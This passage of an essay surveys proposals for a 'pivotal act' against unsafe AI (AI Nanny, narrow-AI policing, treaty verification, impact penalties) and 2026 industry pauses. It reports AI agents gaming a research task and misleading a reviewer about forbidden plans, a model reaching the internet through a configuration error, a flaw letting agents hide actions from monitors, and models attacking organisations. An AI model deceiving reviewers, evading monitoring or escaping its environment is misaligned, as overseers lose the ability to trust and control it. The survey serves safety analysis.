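The majority rule may prevent the Nanny from working. If most people opposed constant surveillance, the Nanny would have to either stop watching them or disobey them. Goertzel also imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the Nanny starts, when nobody can undo the mistake. He replies only "Oops" and offers no solution.

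No impact penalty could permit this design, because the Nanny would change how everyone on Earth lives. Most of its goals have nothing to do with preventing unsafe AI. Its term ends after 200 years, but until then it must guard continuously, with no natural limit on effort. Goertzel also suggests launching it again for another couple of centuries if people still haven't solved the hard problems.

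### A nanny made of narrow AI

Goertzel's Nanny is so intelligent that controlling it raises the original problem again. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, therefore looks for the simplest and safest system that could do the guarding. He describes a contradiction in which a general AI must exist to prevent other general AIs, but must not exist because nobody can make it safe. To resolve this, he proposes a narrow AI that gets its power from huge amounts of data and other resources instead of general intelligence.

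Turchin's historical model is the machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It did only one thing, but it gave the Allies an enormous advantage in information. They could also tell they were ahead, because Germany would have adopted harder codes if it had had such a machine. Turchin considers this important because a government that can't measure its lead might start a war and lose it.

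In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin describes a plan with four steps. First, a government, most probably through a secret service such as the US National Security Agency, gains a decisive advantage from narrow AI. Second, it uses that advantage to take over the world. Third, it creates an "AI Police" to watch for forbidden AI research and other global dangers. Fourth, it bans advanced AI or develops it slowly along a safe path. Turchin says he doesn't recommend this plan, which he describes as starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage.

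Some versions of the advantage would not lead to the third step. A system that wins nuclear standoffs, for example, can't find a hidden laboratory, though one that reads everyone's secrets could be used for policing almost directly. Turchin also thinks any such advantage might last no more than a year, so the government would have to turn victory into permanent surveillance quickly.

The surveillance would produce many false alarms. Suppose ten million people have the skills to work on forbidden AI and 100 of them are doing so. A detector that catches 99% of the guilty and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent would flag 99 guilty people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flagged person in a hundred would be guilty. The police would have to investigate thousands of people or arrest them on weak evidence.

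Turchin lists the larger dangers: a world war after a miscalculation, permanent totalitarian rule, and a corrupt government that pursues its own profit. The AI Police might also miss projects run by the government itself. He would much prefer countries to form a committee through the United Nations, though he thinks it would still need an AI Police.

The narrow AI in this plan might only sift messages or suggest moves, and its direct effect on the world could be small. A state then carries out the conquest and the arrests. The guarding must continue indefinitely, and the plan's safety depends on the people who control the police.

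### Tools for verifying an international halt

Governments could also agree on a halt and use AI to check that everyone complies. Mayer counts a global institution as a pivotal act if it regulates AI well enough to prevent a misaligned AGI. Arbital is stricter and treats a worldwide monitoring regime as a borderline case.

Inspectors would mostly look for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written by MIRI researchers in 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run at the limit would take a thousand chips just under 12 days and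 16 chips about two years.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They believe governments could eventually verify an agreement this way, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet and nobody has tested it against determined cheats. They also warn that such systems need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

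Their study concerns projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Enforcing a halt as strict as the one in MIRI's draft would require finding much smaller clusters, which somebody could hide in an ordinary office building. Better algorithms make such clusters more capable every year, so the problem gets harder. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The treaty would then have to lower its limit repeatedly or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. The MIRI draft includes restrictions on research.

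### Proofs that rival governments can check

AI might help most with getting both sides to trust the monitoring devices. A government won't allow a rival's device into its data centres if the device could steal secrets, and the rival won't rely on a device that the host could fool. Both sides could demand a mathematical proof that the device's software reports only what the treaty requires. Each could then verify it with its own checker, without trusting the other side or the AI that wrote the proof. This is the closest the theorem oracle comes to a pivotal use, although the oracle would be only one part of a large effort by governments.

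Formal verification has recently become more practical. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes the models of late 2025 as crossing a threshold in formal proof, and explains that language models suit the work because they can suggest likely proofs and a proof checker rejects the wrong ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that verified software used to be extremely laborious to produce, and expects AI coding agents to make it possible for many more parts of AI infrastructure. These could include limits on which systems an AI agent may operate in and on how much data can leave a building.

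*Provably safe systems* (2023) goes much further. It would require AIs to supply a proof that each action they recommend is safe, and people could check the proof whether or not the AI was aligned. ARIA, a British research agency, originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. It has since revised its thinking, partly because of the pace of AI progress.

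Everyone would have to adopt such a rule, so it would need its own treaty and inspectors. The guarantees also have limits. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification gives a complete guarantee only under the stated assumptions, and current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. A proof about a monitoring device's software is more realistic than a proof about an AI's behaviour, but it wouldn't cover chips that a government never declared, or someone drilling into the device.

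The strongest objection is still Yudkowsky's doubt that countries would accept monitoring strict enough to work. Better tools can remove one excuse for refusing, and building them mostly requires abilities that AI already has. Of the proposals, verification therefore requires the least from the AI but the most from governments. An AI can finish building and testing the tools, but the inspections must continue for as long as the halt does. The halt also has to be used to achieve something, such as solving alignment or producing a generation of smarter researchers.

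### Who carries out the large act

Only Goertzel's Nanny would carry out the large act itself. The fast researchers, enhancement, the narrow-AI police and verification keep the AI's own impact small only by leaving that act to people, and the theorem oracle would do the same if anyone found a pivotal use for it. The intended effect is just as large, because the operators order the scanner or the treatment for what people will do with it. A penalty that compared the world with the baseline over several decades would count those consequences too, so the AI might still refuse.

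If the AI hands people a scanner, treatment or inspection tool, it doesn't need the skills to overpower anyone, and people can examine the product and decide not to use it. But a penalty on the AI's own behaviour doesn't protect against what people do after the handover.

| Task | Would it be enough? | Intended effect and side effects | What the AI must be able to do | Does the AI's task end? | Who carries out the large act? |
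|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem oracle | No known pivotal use | One bit per theorem, or as large as whatever people build from its designs | Superhuman mathematics, inside a secure box | Yes | People, if anyone |
| Fifty fast researchers | Perhaps, if they solve alignment and somebody applies the solution | Small at first, then very large; the scans might lead to dangerous brain-like AI | Very advanced engineering without modelling minds | Yes | The researchers |
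| Intelligence enhancement | Probably only with a halt lasting decades | A few people at first; hard to reverse | Genetics and brain science beyond what people know | Yes, though safety tests take many years | The enhanced people |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Yes, if it works as designed | Changes almost everything | More general intelligence than any human, plus worldwide surveillance and robots | Only on paper, since people could renew it after 200 years | The AI |
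| Turchin's narrow-AI version | Only while one state keeps control | Conquest, mass surveillance and many false alarms | Superhuman skill in a narrow field such as intelligence work | No | A government |
| Tools for verifying a halt | Only if governments want a halt and use the time well | A worldwide limit on AI, with intrusive inspections | Mostly abilities that AI has now | Building the tools ends, but monitoring doesn't | Governments |

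## Whether many modest contributions could replace a single act

In most of these proposals, people carry out the large act after an AI has given them something useful. They could instead spread the work over many institutions and years, with many AIs each helping a little. In 2022 Critch and Christiano, who both take the danger from AI seriously, argued that looking for a single act was a mistake.

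### What the plan does to the people who hold it

The earlier of Critch's two posts is about an AI team that plans to use its AGI to shut down every other project by force, even if no one is hurt. The team might hack its rivals' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threaten them. Critch thinks such a plan does damage years before anyone has an AI that could carry it out.

The team would have to hire people who are comfortable treating the rest of the world as an opponent, and other institutions would stop trusting it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect newcomers who had ordinary opinions. If it got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before a rival could intervene. Employees also change jobs and talk, and a company that hears of another laboratory's plan to destroy its hardware will fear for its own staff and race harder. In *Pivotal outcomes and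 pivotal processes*, Critch adds that executives should worry too, because a developer who would break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

An impact penalty would not reassure the rivals. It limits side effects at best, and the loss of their projects is the intended effect.

Critch accepts the danger that motivates a pivotal act, including the risk from other projects if the first group lets them continue. But he would say that stopping them is up to the whole world, because he sees no reason why the group must do it alone. The group will probably have other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible, and the outsiders can then help regulate AI. Critch even wants humanity to have devices that can disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he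 objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build them.

Critch's predictions about distrust and fear are plausible, though he gives no examples of organisations that suffered this way. Even if he is right, a pivotal act could still be necessary. If nothing else would prevent extinction, a team might reasonably accept a bad reputation and unhappy staff, so his argument depends heavily on whether he has an alternative.

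### A pivotal process

His alternative is a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions together bring about a change as large as a pivotal act would. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

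Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough. He thinks a process is safer than a single act because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody keeps alarming everyone else. He does not predict that humanity will manage such a process.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that the example seemed less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example "to be frank about these things being scary".

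Other readers found practical problems. Software that could recognise a rogue AI anywhere would be large, complicated and often updated, so a capable AI could probably hack it. A false alarm might destroy a hospital or data centre. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia, a device in the United States would have to attack another country.

A defender of pivotal processes could choose more ordinary measures, such as chip registers, security updates and laws that make companies liable for accidents. These are much less frightening, but Yudkowsky can ask how they would stop a careless group from building the dangerous AI anyway. Someone still has to list the measures and explain why they would be enough together.

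### Christiano's ordinary contributions

Christiano is pessimistic about politics. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy because it requires a kind of coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he gave humanity an even chance of rising to a new challenge of this size, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his estimate.

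He nevertheless thinks that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any one act being pivotal. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if AIs with careful owners had already repaired software flaws and taken easy profits, a new unaligned AI would have less to exploit.

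Christiano also objects to acts that depend on overwhelming power. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano admits that a worldwide policy change would be an unusual success, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

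The two men also disagree about timing. Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas, notice problems and propose corrections well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly as well. He also thinks people can check such work, because in almost every field verifying an answer is much easier than finding one. In his ranking of plans, Yudkowsky put alignment research among the more dangerous jobs to give an AI.

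### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on part of this job. They chose ten known failures of language models, including deception, flattery of the user, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

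Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring AI then read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. So these agents had limits on time and computing power much like those of a task-directed AI.

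The score for each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100% (0.3/0.6). Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of the benchmarks shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

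For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed 85% on average, while the ideas of six experienced human researchers closed 20%.

Twenty-eight researchers, each given up to eight hours, contributed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

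Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model to align a stronger one. They measured the results with Petri, a tool in which one AI improvises conversations to provoke misbehaviour in another. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The released version, which had all of that training, closed 72%.

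This supports Christiano's claim that AIs can help with alignment before they can overpower anyone. It also supports his claim about checking, though only for problems that already have a test. Yudkowsky was worried about controlling AIs far more capable than people, and nobody has a benchmark for that.

The experiment has weaknesses that matter for the larger plan. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The trained models also followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The test of general abilities was too coarse to reject any of the methods for this decline. Known tests can also miss the worst problems. After the incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

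A later review also found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a later model might.

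Their most important warning is that automated research may advance capabilities faster than alignment, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is six years away and alignment also needs six years. If AI triples the speed of capability research but only doubles the speed of alignment research, dangerous AI arrives in two years and the solution in three. Both fields would have advanced much faster, but the world would be in more danger than before. People could avoid this by directing more of the automated research to alignment, but a company that did so alone might fall behind its competitors.

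### Whether small contributions add up

Arbital doesn't count a small addition to a large pool as pivotal, but the pool as a whole can still be useful. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and each of a hundred contributions removes 1% of whatever risk remains. The risk falls to 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Together, these contributions do more than many acts that people would call pivotal, even though each one looks trivial by itself.

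But this assumes that every contribution reduces the risk from every source. Suppose that half of the risk, 25 percentage points, comes from groups that ignore safety research. The same hundred contributions would then bring the total down only to about 34%, and more contributions of this kind could never bring it below 25%.

In an online debate about the term "pivotal act", a critic of the term argued that people rarely make complex systems safe through heroic changes. A nuclear power plant is safe mostly because its engineers add many layers of defence that stop one failure from causing another, though a heroic crew of firefighters can occasionally save a plant. The critic also expected market forces to help, since developers may find that aligned AIs perform better.

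The defender replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads to a good future unless somebody deliberately causes it. "Complex systems rarely need heroes" is a general rule, and people who rely on it would get no warning if AGI were the exception. The rarity of pivotal acts in the past is also weak evidence about a technology with no precedent.

I find the defender's point about market forces stronger than the one about heroes. Christiano himself expects that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. The power plant comparison also leaves out rival projects. Engineers can add safety layers to a plant because one operator controls it, but nobody controls all AI projects, and any of them can skip those layers. Still, the deliberate effort this requires could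 come from a hundred governments and companies each doing something, instead of from one enormous act.

### The project that drops the penalty

This problem is especially acute for impact penalties. TurnTrout lists several reasons why a company might cut corners. The penalty takes time to implement and uses extra computing power. Training may also take longer, because a careful team would start with an AI that does almost nothing and loosen the penalty slowly. A competitor could avoid all of this, and TurnTrout warns that the first person to discard the penalty "ends the game".

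This example uses invented numbers to show how much it matters whether the last project joins in. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, or 0.1% if they use a good penalty.

| Projects using the penalty | No catastrophe in 1 year | No catastrophe in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.003% |
| Nine of ten | 89% | 32% |
| All ten | 99% | 90% |

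If nine projects adopt the penalty, the world's chance of getting through the first year rises from 35% to 89%, so "ends the game" is too strong for the short run. Over ten years, though, the tenth project alone brings the chance down to about a third. Voluntary penalties can gain time, but somebody still has to persuade or stop the last project, which was the original reason for wanting a pivotal act.

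### Whether low-impact AIs suit this picture better

A low-impact AI is much better suited to a small job than to a worldwide halt. In the earlier illustration, the halt had an impact of 1,000, and the operators had to loosen the penalty dangerously before the AI would carry it out. Suppose instead that 10,000 AIs each do one ten-thousandth of the work, with an impact of 0.1. At the broom's setting of μ = 0.1, each AI loses only 0.01 points, so it will do its share under a penalty that is still strict enough to prevent a flood.

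Replacing a single act with many modest jobs works only if each job has a small impact by itself. Suppose governments are ready to sign a treaty and lack only one inspection tool. The AI that builds the tool would count the whole treaty as its impact, because without the tool there would be no treaty. If several other groups were about to finish similar tools, the same job would count for very little. So a strict impact penalty permits an AI to help where others could replace it, but Arbital's definition of a pivotal act excludes that kind of contribution.

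Many small contributions can also add up to large harms, a cumulative risk that Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged. Their fix is to make each AI indifferent to the others, which stops it from relying on or cooperating with them but gives no estimate of the AIs' combined effect.

A penalty limits how far each AI pushes the world, whatever the direction. If 10,000 AIs each push by 0.1 in unrelated directions, most of the pushes cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 × √10,000, or 10. If they all push the same way, the total is 1,000. The penalty allows both, so the result depends on what the AIs' owners order. Thousands of AIs might make software safer and treaties easier to enforce. They might equally help thousands of companies automate faster and give up more of their decisions, which is how Christiano imagines people gradually losing control.

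Some evidence suggests that groups of AIs need testing as groups. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a study in which teams of AI agents with a common goal found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. A penalty tested on one agent at a time might not prevent this. Somebody has to monitor the agents' combined impact and be able to reduce it, which again requires people who can act together.

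### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has moved towards relying on people. In 2013 Yudkowsky still usually talked about MIRI, or a very similar group, creating an AI friendly to humanity. By 2017 MIRI had adopted the plan for a minimal AGI described earlier and was working on new technical foundations for such a system. In late 2020 Soares reported limited progress on this research and said senior staff had become more pessimistic about it. In 2023 MIRI made policy its top priority, with the main aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Public communication was the second priority, and technical research continued with lower expectations.

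MIRI still wants one enormous, deliberate change rather than the many ordinary contributions Christiano describes. But it has lost confidence in the technical approach and moved to a political one, asking governments to make the change without a powerful AI. This fits one of Critch's readers' observation that a plan requiring less technical ability requires more political ability.

Yudkowsky's questions to Critch now apply to his own side, because a worldwide halt also needs people to monitor computers and deal with countries that refuse. MIRI's draft treaty is much more specific than Critch's immune system proposal about what inspectors would monitor, but governments would still have to agree to it.

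### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 give some evidence about whether many modest contributions could replace a single act. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

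On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles. At the end of the month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

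OpenAI's training pause, mentioned earlier, began after one of its models used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

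Anthropic's delay is longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to stricter safety requirements, not to any incident, and promised to extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

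Six weeks is about 6% of the two years within which Yudkowsky expects careless groups to catch up with the leader. A slowdown of that size wouldn't meet Arbital's definition of pivotal even if every company joined in, and this one applies to a single company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic still races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, and so encourages others to race.

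These pauses are better evidence that companies can stop individually than that they can stop together, because each company chose when to pause and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. The pauses also count against the claim that nobody in a race will ever slow down. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its initial public offering, when investors presumably wanted it to go ahead.

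The executives now say voluntary restraint isn't enough. Amodei wants US law to require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He would also let the government block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after the September declarations.

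Critch had predicted that outsiders would help once companies showed them what AI could do. So far this has persuaded the companies' own employees and executives more than the US government, though eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to follow the rules and small ones couldn't. He says the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Axios adds that safety advocates have long worried about such models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, because their users may leave them with few guardrails. A law that covered only the largest laboratories would also leave these users free to drop an impact penalty.
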